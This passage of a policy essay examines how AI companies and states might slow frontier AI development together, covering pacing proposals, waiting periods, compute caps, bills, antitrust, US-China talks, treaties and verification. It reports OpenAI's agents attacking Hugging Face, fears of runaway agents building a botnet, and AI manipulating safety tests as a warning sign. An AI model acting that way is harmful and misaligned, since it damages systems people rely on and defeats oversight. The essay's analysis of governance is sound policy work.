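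For states, the more promising approach is to make losing less frightening. In the earlier example of a side deciding whether to race, v was the value that side placed on a rival's safe win compared with its own, and racing was better only if v was below 0.5. A guarantee that raised v from 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore make slowing down the better choice. Joining the leader's project could provide such a guarantee if partners received a share of the income and a real say in how the system was used.

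The guarantee must also be hard for the winner to withdraw. A partner would be safer if it controlled some of the chips the system ran on, or if the system needed its consent for major decisions. Giving the partner its own copy would protect it better against domination, but two governments rather than one could then make a fatal mistake with the system.

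## Slowing AI companies together

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, but it risks much less if its rivals slow down too. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest competitor, and following a safety rule would delay either company by two months. If only the leader follows the rule, its lead shrinks to one month. If both follow it, the lead stays at three months and both have two more months for safety work.

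In the second half of 2026, the heads of several leading American AI companies said they wanted to slow down together. By early December they had agreed to audits, but not to a common limit on speed.

### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about AI that automates AI research. They warned that progress could speed up until nobody could understand or control the resulting systems. Society might then need "the option to buy time", but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve, without halting development.

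The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They asked for the ability to slow down rather than a slowdown, so someone who wanted to continue at full speed for now could also sign.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In an assurance game, it helps to know that senior people at rival companies share the worry. But the employees signed as individuals and didn't commit their employers to anything.

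### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei went further and called for a slowdown because he worried that AI progress could outrun people's ability to control the results. AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable systems, with less and less human work.

The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and he urged every leading developer to act as if the attack had been its own failure.

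His plan has three steps, which companies and governments don't have to take strictly in order:

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors work inside each company with access like that of employees | Anthropic committed itself immediately and wants governments to require the same of others |
| Democratic coordination | Companies adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | All leading developers in democratic countries, with government support |
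| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones and ways to check compliance | Governments |

Embedded evaluators would report incidents at a company, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei suggests organisations such as METR for this role and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

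Evaluators matter to a race because rivals cannot otherwise tell whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down. Evaluators at Anthropic can reassure OpenAI, but they can't tell Anthropic what OpenAI is doing, so having evaluators does little for coordination until every company has them. Who appoints them also matters, because an evaluator whom a company can replace has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI chose its own investigators after the Hugging Face attack.

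A slowdown helps only if developers use the extra time well. Amodei wants them to study and correct the faults of current models, while evaluators confirm that they are doing so. The public would also have more time to decide how society should use the technology.

### How the other companies responded

Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relays a report that Sam Altman told employees on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories. Three days later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman said that focusing more on safety would be worth the cost.

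According to Parekh, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the essay within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed, and Washington called it a hoax.

The companies have done different things since then. In late November, Amodei published a second essay, which described several measures that Anthropic had taken alone. As Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports:

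- Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next models in November but will now wait until January or later, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse.
- It moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others.
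- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones.

Anthropic delayed pretraining because it wanted time to improve the next model's alignment and to protect that model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The delay was not a response to an incident.

OpenAI's clearest act of restraint, its pause in reinforcement learning, came before Amodei's first essay. Altman has also explained to employees three pacing proposals discussed in the industry. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon learn how hard it is to get every leading developer to agree on one. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities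 improved. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) also quotes him as saying that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

Constantin notes that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model one day before Amodei asked Congress to limit the practice. Hassabis could support a common limit without contradicting himself while his company used every legal method. But the episode shows that support from a rival's chief executive changes little while there is no rule.

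### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) also lists Amodei and Huang among the executives at the White House meeting.

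The companies promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by the board (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*; Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The promises are voluntary, though Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company can improve its models. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If an auditor found a problem, the company might be persuaded to stop, but it could also carry on.

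The Accord could still help with a later slowdown because several rivals accepted the same kind of outside checks at the same time. If the auditors gained access to training records, they could eventually verify a limit on speed as well.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei's November essay asks Congress for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes much of the proposed wording, and Parekh summarises all five principles:

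1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a new frontier model each time they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
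4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** A model that reached certain levels of capability could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

These rules would cover training and internal use as well as release. Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He also says complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly causes. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

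The fourth and fifth principles would affect competitors differently. If the government blocks models above a certain capability until they are safer, the leader reaches that level first and has to wait while its rivals catch up. A waiting period for every company's new models would better preserve the companies' relative positions, so a leading company has less reason to oppose it.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

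Companies have used AI for years to write code and speed up calculations, and Amodei doesn't want to ban this. He thinks it is dangerous when a model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding, and that successor then builds another. He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones, and compares this period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A qualified government agency could make it much longer.

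A 60-day wait sets a company's research back by less than 60 days, because its researchers can still use the previous model. Suppose research would be 3 times as fast with the new model as without AI, and is 2.5 times as fast with the old one. During the wait, the company does 150 days' worth of unaided work instead of 180. The new model could do the missing 30 days' worth in 10 days, so the setback is 10 days. If the old model made research only 1.5 times as fast, the setback would be 30 days. The rule therefore slows a company most when each model is much better than the last, which is when a runaway process is most likely. Setbacks from successive models also add up.

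Researchers have estimated the total delay using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Lifland. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, while Lifland estimated the delay to earlier milestones.

| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
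|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later (60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

Lifland's figures are the middle of a very wide range. They also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Both sets of estimates rely on the same forecast, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. But unless both are far too low, the agency would have to extend the proposed wait to provide the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

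The agency would have to decide when a model's capabilities are "significantly greater". Parekh notes that Amodei credits OpenAI for a new metric based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text. Perplexity is hard to dispute but may miss skills that a model gains in later stages of training.

The law would also have to specify what the new model is compared with. If that is the best model in the industry, only the leader has to wait, and its rivals can use the time to catch up. If it is the company's own previous model, any company that makes a big improvement has to wait.

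**A company could evade the limit** by dividing a large improvement into several small ones, none of which counts as significant. It could also describe capability research as safety research, since Anthropic's version of the wait lets safety and security staff use the new model immediately. Or it could use unmonitored chips to break the rule. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore argues that almost any limit on AI research, including a waiting period, needs reliable records of how companies use their computing power.

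### Limiting computing power

Those records would also allow a more direct limit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes capping the share of its computing power that a company can use to make AI more capable. In the paper's example, this share falls from 66% to 20%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company could therefore earn more from its existing models while it slowed down, which would make the cap easier to accept.

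Companies would record who ran each computing job, on which chips, and with what code and data. People and AI systems would classify the jobs, and the companies would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them.

Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could get around the basic method. It might mislabel its research or use outside computing power that its records don't cover. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total computing power, a company with a 15% cap could secretly use 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows but still far less than 66%.

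In a post introducing the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The estimate is rough and comes from supporters of the policy, but it suggests a strict cap could slow development much more than a 60-day wait. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up a more lasting system.

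### Bills that would bind every company

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. That power stops one company at a time, and its rivals can keep going. Whether the proposals would slow all competitors together depends on their other provisions:

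| Proposal | Rule that applies to all leading developers | Could it slow them all together? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Not directly |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | It would slow releases |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast capabilities grow if the government requires them | Yes |

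Under the MONITOR Act's approval rule, a company waiting for permission to release a model would know that its competitors needed permission too. But the rule would not by itself stop any of them from using unreleased models for research.

The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's fourth and fifth principles because it covers the growth of capabilities. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts that AI will be able to fully automate AI research during 2027. If that is right, the limits would come too late.

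*Analyzing SB 27* is about a California bill that combines a waiting period with a cap on computing power for research. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 8 December. Both limits would start in April 2027 and apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. The bill leaves the length of the wait and the size of the cap blank.

Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it but describe several ways around it. Its limits cover only models whose training took more than 10 trillion trillion calculations. As methods improve, models below that threshold could outperform the older, larger ones that the rule allows, so a company could do its research with smaller models. Startups could also use a leading company's newest model for research without waiting, and the results might reach that company. Independent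 checks of how developers use their computing power would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

### The antitrust obstacle

Rival AI companies might prefer to agree on a limit without waiting for a law, but Amodei warned in September that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay better models, customers could argue that the companies had formed a cartel to avoid competing on quality.

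AI companies that agreed to slow down together might violate antitrust law even if their intentions were good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do inferior and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. AI companies would need a similar argument to defend an agreement to slow down, although their lawyers could point out that the danger is much greater and that the companies are not fixing prices.

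A promise by the Justice Department not to sue would help, but private parties can also bring antitrust cases and claim three times their losses. The uncertainty alone may discourage companies from discussing a joint slowdown in any detail.

Several options carry less legal risk. A company can slow down on its own, as Anthropic did, and hope that others follow. Companies can share safety research. They can also jointly ask Congress for a rule, which they could then obey without needing an agreement with each other. Congress could also pass a narrow exemption that lets companies agree on safety limits under government supervision, as long as they don't discuss prices or customers. An exemption would be quicker to use than a detailed regulation, but it would not force a reluctant company to join.

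### Who benefits from a slowdown?

A leading company has an obvious interest in a slowdown that keeps it ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself and to trusting Amodei with so much power.

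Amodei's interest in the policy doesn't make it wrong, and several of his rivals supported it. His November proposals also answer part of Karpf's objection by leaving the main decisions to a government agency. But Congress should check which companies each rule would favour. An expensive audit, for example, would burden a small competitor more, which is a good reason to apply the rules only to developers near the frontier.

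Slowing down may also cost a company less than its leaders suggest. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after it announced its measures. Investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

### Promises that a company can withdraw

Anthropic describes its measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. It had already abandoned its promise to pause training, and its 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require. The difference makes sense, because a company that waits alone bears all the disadvantages of waiting. For the same reason, voluntary action is unlikely to produce the slowdown that Amodei thinks is necessary.

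A voluntary measure can still show whether a rule is workable. Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait partly because it lets a company practise the method. If Anthropic finds that staff constantly need exceptions, legislators can learn from that before writing a law.

### Progress stored up during a pause

Amodei called the six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers will keep improving their methods during the delay, and they can apply what they learn to the model they start training in January.

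A longer pause could store up much more progress. If companies stopped training but continued to buy chips and develop ideas, they might make a sudden leap as soon as the pause ended. Safety researchers would then face a bigger change than without the pause. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. He finds pacing more promising because a government could adjust the speed as conditions changed, but he complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice.

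A cap on computing power for research reduces this problem, since it limits the experiments that produce new ideas. But it doesn't stop companies from collecting chips. If a regulator lifted a 15% cap and a company returned to spending 66% of its computing power on research, the computing power it used for research would more than quadruple overnight. The regulator would therefore need to raise the cap gradually.

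### Is pacing too little?

Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to assume that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Someone who shares that assumption can see a few extra months as valuable, but Mowshowitz doesn't share it. If he is right, a rule that brought every company up to Anthropic's standards would still leave far too much danger.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio argues that if enough safety-minded employees left, their employers would find it harder to develop AI quickly and to claim they were doing so responsibly. But the companies would also lose the people most likely to object to a reckless decision or report a broken promise. Those people are most useful when there is a rule to enforce and an outside body to report to. Without either, executives can ignore them, as they reportedly did when two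 OpenAI employees warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. Bengio's advice is therefore strongest for employees of companies that refuse outside oversight.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. Some of his colleagues' work suggests that a slowdown would shrink the lead less than one might expect. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Parrack adds that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that this advantage will matter more as AI does more of the research. But Parrack also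 considers ways the advantage could fail, for example if export controls on chips broke down or China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate.

These arguments support a domestic slowdown of months, and perhaps a year or two. They don't show that the United States could slow down alone for as long as Lifland thinks necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

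## Agreements and deterrence between states

A law that slows American AI companies would leave Chinese ones free to continue. The two governments can agree on limits and check each other's compliance, or one can try to force the other to slow down. The weakest agreements only require the two sides to talk. Stronger ones would reduce the danger more, but each government would have to give up more and know more about what its rival was doing.

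### Talking about incidents

China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two countries established a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. The dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", and neither text's passage on AI limits what anyone may build. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and China expected it "in November 2026". The American text calls the technology "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese text calls it AI. However, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*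 that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name.

An incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. Suppose runaway American AI agents, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, broke into a Chinese power company. China might take this for a deliberate attack and retaliate, unless the United States quickly explained what had happened and helped stop the agents. But the channel would not make racing less attractive, because each side would still have as much to gain from winning.

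The explanation would also be hard to verify. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could blame a runaway AI, so a warning is more believable if it comes with evidence, such as records of what the agents did. Governments also can't report incidents that their companies haven't noticed, and OpenAI was slow to recognise its part in the Hugging Face attack.

Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents are serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the two sides to use the November round to discuss how to grade risks, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them and what should happen to a side that fails to report.

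Governments may prefer not to disclose AI failures. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out that whoever discloses a failure bears the consequences and may show attackers where the weakness is. They still think both countries would gain from containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before these spread through shared software and third countries. A government is therefore more likely to use a channel for reporting accidents when it needs the other's help than when it could hide the accident.

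The two sides had already discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides were still setting up the incident channel. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for that month. It is unclear whether the round took place.

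Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention a military rule.

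A state's promise to keep humans involved in nuclear launch decisions is almost impossible to check from outside, and an officer who approves every AI recommendation within seconds would technically satisfy it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that all nuclear powers would keep AI out of these decisions, despite recent assurances from several of them.

The dialogue also depends on the wider US-China relationship. According to an analysis from Fudan University, trade negotiators now handle most AI issues because they meet often, and the talks will probably lean towards trade and export controls. These regular meetings give the dialogue a reliable channel, but a trade dispute could end it. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

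### Agreeing when to slow down

A more ambitious agreement would let both countries continue at full speed until they saw certain warning signs. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that Washington and Beijing don't need shared values to agree on this, since neither would benefit from losing control of its systems. She suggests watching for AI doing much more AI research by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, rapid progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and unusual jumps in computing power. If these signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or pause specified kinds of work.

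Governments may find it easier to agree to act if warning signs appear than to accept a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated can sign believing the signs will never appear, while a worried one gets a commitment to act if they do.

The trigger for slowing down has to come before a system reaches the dangerous level. For example, if a worrying capability doubles every two months and evaluators report every four, a system at a quarter of the dangerous level in one report could reach that level by the next. Developers would therefore have to slow down at or below a quarter of the dangerous level.

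The leading country would probably see signs of danger first. If only the leader has to slow down, it loses part of its lead, so it has a reason to hide the evidence. If both have to slow down, the country behind must do so because of tests on a system it can't examine, and may suspect that the leader invented the danger. Outside evaluators would need access to the leading systems in both countries, and each government would have to trust their results.

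A country could also leave an agreement without formally withdrawing, by denying that the signs had appeared. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that complying is the better choice. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering. The Task Force publicly lists countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere more cautious about dealing with them. Similar pressure might work on a small country that hosted a reckless AI developer. It would be much weaker against the United States or China, because few countries could afford to cut either of them off.

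### A treaty against superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. As quoted by Roussel and colleagues, it calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Roussel and colleagues also cite polls in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

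The statement gives conditions for ending the ban but leaves the details to governments. It doesn't define a technical threshold, create an inspection body or say what should happen if a country refuses. A government couldn't enforce the ban as written, because nobody can tell before training a system whether it will count as superintelligent.

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to fill this gap with a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. The agreement would forbid training any model with more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) calculations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's pacing bill, and about a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. People could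 keep using existing AI that is considered safe.

The draft uses such a low limit partly because the same amount of computing power achieves more each year. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run at the limit would achieve in two years what takes eight times as much computing power today, and in four years what takes 64 times as much. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

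The draft treaty would require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost roughly half a million dollars in total, and to let inspectors monitor it. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to help the others confirm that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. Without this rule, a country could prepare to race while still in the treaty and leave when it was ready. But a government that has decided to leave may not cooperate, and the others would then have to let it go or stop it by force. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, have argued that governments must be willing to destroy an illegal data centre if nothing else works.

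The research ban may be the weakest part of the agreement, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily tell whether a mathematician is working on a better training method. A ban would still keep companies from openly hiring thousands of people to do such work, and would make it hard to test ideas on a large scale. It would also stop some research that could have made AI safer, unless regulators could reliably distinguish that research from the kind they meant to ban.

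Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for their agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the November summit to oppose global rules that might constrain AI. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has argued that a one-sided halt would give China an enormous advantage. According to Roussel and colleagues, the institute's main example is a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, which the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced shortly after the 2025 statement. The plan is a good reason for the United States not to stop alone, but it doesn't show that China would refuse to stop if the United States also stopped.

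Waiting could make a treaty harder to agree on. In their moratorium model, Roussel and colleagues find that pausing is in a state's interest in more cases when nobody is sure that superintelligence can be built. Once it looks certain that it can, the leading state becomes more confident of winning and a state that is behind becomes more desperate. Evidence of danger that would persuade governments to sign may therefore arrive at the same time as evidence that superintelligence is achievable, which makes them want to win the race.

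### One project instead of two

A joint project between states would go further by replacing rival projects. In a 2023 paper, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would share the benefits and ban such work elsewhere, but companies could still make AI for narrow purposes.

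With no competitor close behind, the consortium could take as much time as its members allowed. But the members would have to verify that nobody was running a secret project, which would require the same inspections as a moratorium. They would also have to protect the consortium's own work.

A member that left the consortium with a copy of its latest model could do more damage than a country that broke a moratorium. The departing member would start at the frontier, while a country that broke a moratorium imposed early would have to start from old models. Dividing the model's weights between several countries, so that none could run it alone, might prevent this, but it would also make the system slower and more awkward to use.

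Members of a joint project might disagree about when to deploy the system and who should control it. If they gave control to one director or one country, they would recreate the danger of permanent domination that the project is supposed to avoid. A monopoly would also remove a benefit of competition, since a rival's researchers may notice mistakes that the project's own staff have missed.

The United States proposed something similar for nuclear technology in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all potentially dangerous atomic work. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021), who studied the plan for lessons about powerful technologies, conclude that radical schemes for international control can win wide but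 tenuous and brief support, even from sceptics. A joint AI project would face the same dispute over who gives up an advantage first, since the United States would have to share its lead before it knew that the arrangement worked.

### What inspectors could check

All the stronger agreements depend on verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is complying. Advanced AI chips are the most promising thing to check because only a few companies can make them and large AI projects need huge numbers of them.

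The table shows how quickly different groups of chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ calculations. It assumes that each H100 performs 500 trillion calculations a second in practice and needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including power for cooling and other equipment.

| Number of H100 chips | Time to reach the limit | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 22 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 1.4 megawatts |
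| 100,000 | 6 hours | 140 megawatts |

A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can see its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips could fit into an ordinary warehouse or factory. It could exceed MIRI's limit within a month but would need 63 years for a training run 1,000 times that limit, which is closer to the size of recent frontier models. Small hidden sites therefore matter much less than large ones, unless better methods let small sites do far more with the same chips.

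Counting chips works only if inspectors know where the chips are. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The 1,000 chips in the table would be less than 1% of that middle estimate. Inspectors could most easily track new chips, starting at the factory, so a register would become more reliable as old chips wore out or became obsolete.

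Checking what the chips are doing is harder, because a data centre serving customers can look the same from outside as one training a new model. Companies and armies also won't want foreign inspectors to read their data or copy their models.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods for overseeing projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several methods at once. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test some of the technology, and a determined state would have good reason to look for flaws in it.

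One possible verification method uses records of each computing job. The chips would save occasional snapshots of a model during training, and the developer would keep a detailed account of how the model changed from one snapshot to the next. Inspectors could repeat a small, randomly chosen part of the calculation on a secure computer and check whether the result matched, without having to take the model or its data away.

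Inspectors can monitor a large site by checking a small random sample of its chips. If 1% of the registered chips were doing forbidden work, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the site had 10,000 chips or a million. This method doesn't detect unregistered chips.

Progress in algorithms leaves few physical traces. A new idea can fit in a short document, and a few people may be able to develop it. Inspectors could interview researchers, look for sudden falls in the computing power a company needs, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. These methods might expose a large secret programme, but they could easily miss a small team. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI could help monitor agreements, though each side would first have to trust that AI.

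In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord criticises the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention for its lack of effective verification. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. The largest AI data centres are harder to hide than biology laboratories, but the case shows that a major power may sign a treaty mainly to restrain others.

Baker is more hopeful in a 2023 study of nuclear verification. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking large AI projects would be no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control. He recommends building an incomplete system early and giving it the authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want a serious agreement. This advice is especially useful for AI because new chip security could take years to develop and install, and governments may decide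 to slow down with only months to spare.

### How much certainty is enough?

In an assurance game, a state needs only enough confidence, not proof, that its rival is showing restraint. The earlier example from the moratorium model, in which a lone racer wins 90% of the time, shows how good the inspections would have to be. C is again the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

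Suppose inspections never raise a false alarm but sometimes miss a violation. If they find nothing, each state becomes more confident that its rival is complying. The table shows how often inspections must catch a violation for a clean report to be reassuring enough.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Confidence needed | Detection rate needed if a state starts 50% confident | Detection rate needed if it starts 20% confident |
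|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 50% | 88% |
| 5 | 38% | None | 59% |
| 10 | 14% | None | None |

If governments start with little trust and consider a catastrophe only three times as bad as winning is good, they need very reliable inspections. Much weaker inspections are enough if they fear a catastrophe more. Persuading leaders of the danger can therefore partly substitute for improving verification, and vice versa.

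Inspections can also discourage cheating. At C = 1, a state could raise its payoff from 0.5 to 0.63 by secretly racing while its rival pauses. If inspectors caught it, the rival would start racing too, and the cheating state's payoff would fall to about 0.28. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is above 37%.

Deterrence only works if inspectors catch violations early. If a cheating state would still have a 75% chance of winning after being discovered, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises to 91%. An agreement that keeps both sides far from superintelligence is therefore much easier to enforce than one that lets them stop just short of it, because a cheating state would need longer to reach it.

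False alarms are dangerous too. If inspectors have a 5% chance each year of wrongly accusing a country, the chance of at least one false accusation within ten years is about 40%. The accused country should be able to clear its name through a second inspection before its rival resumes racing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

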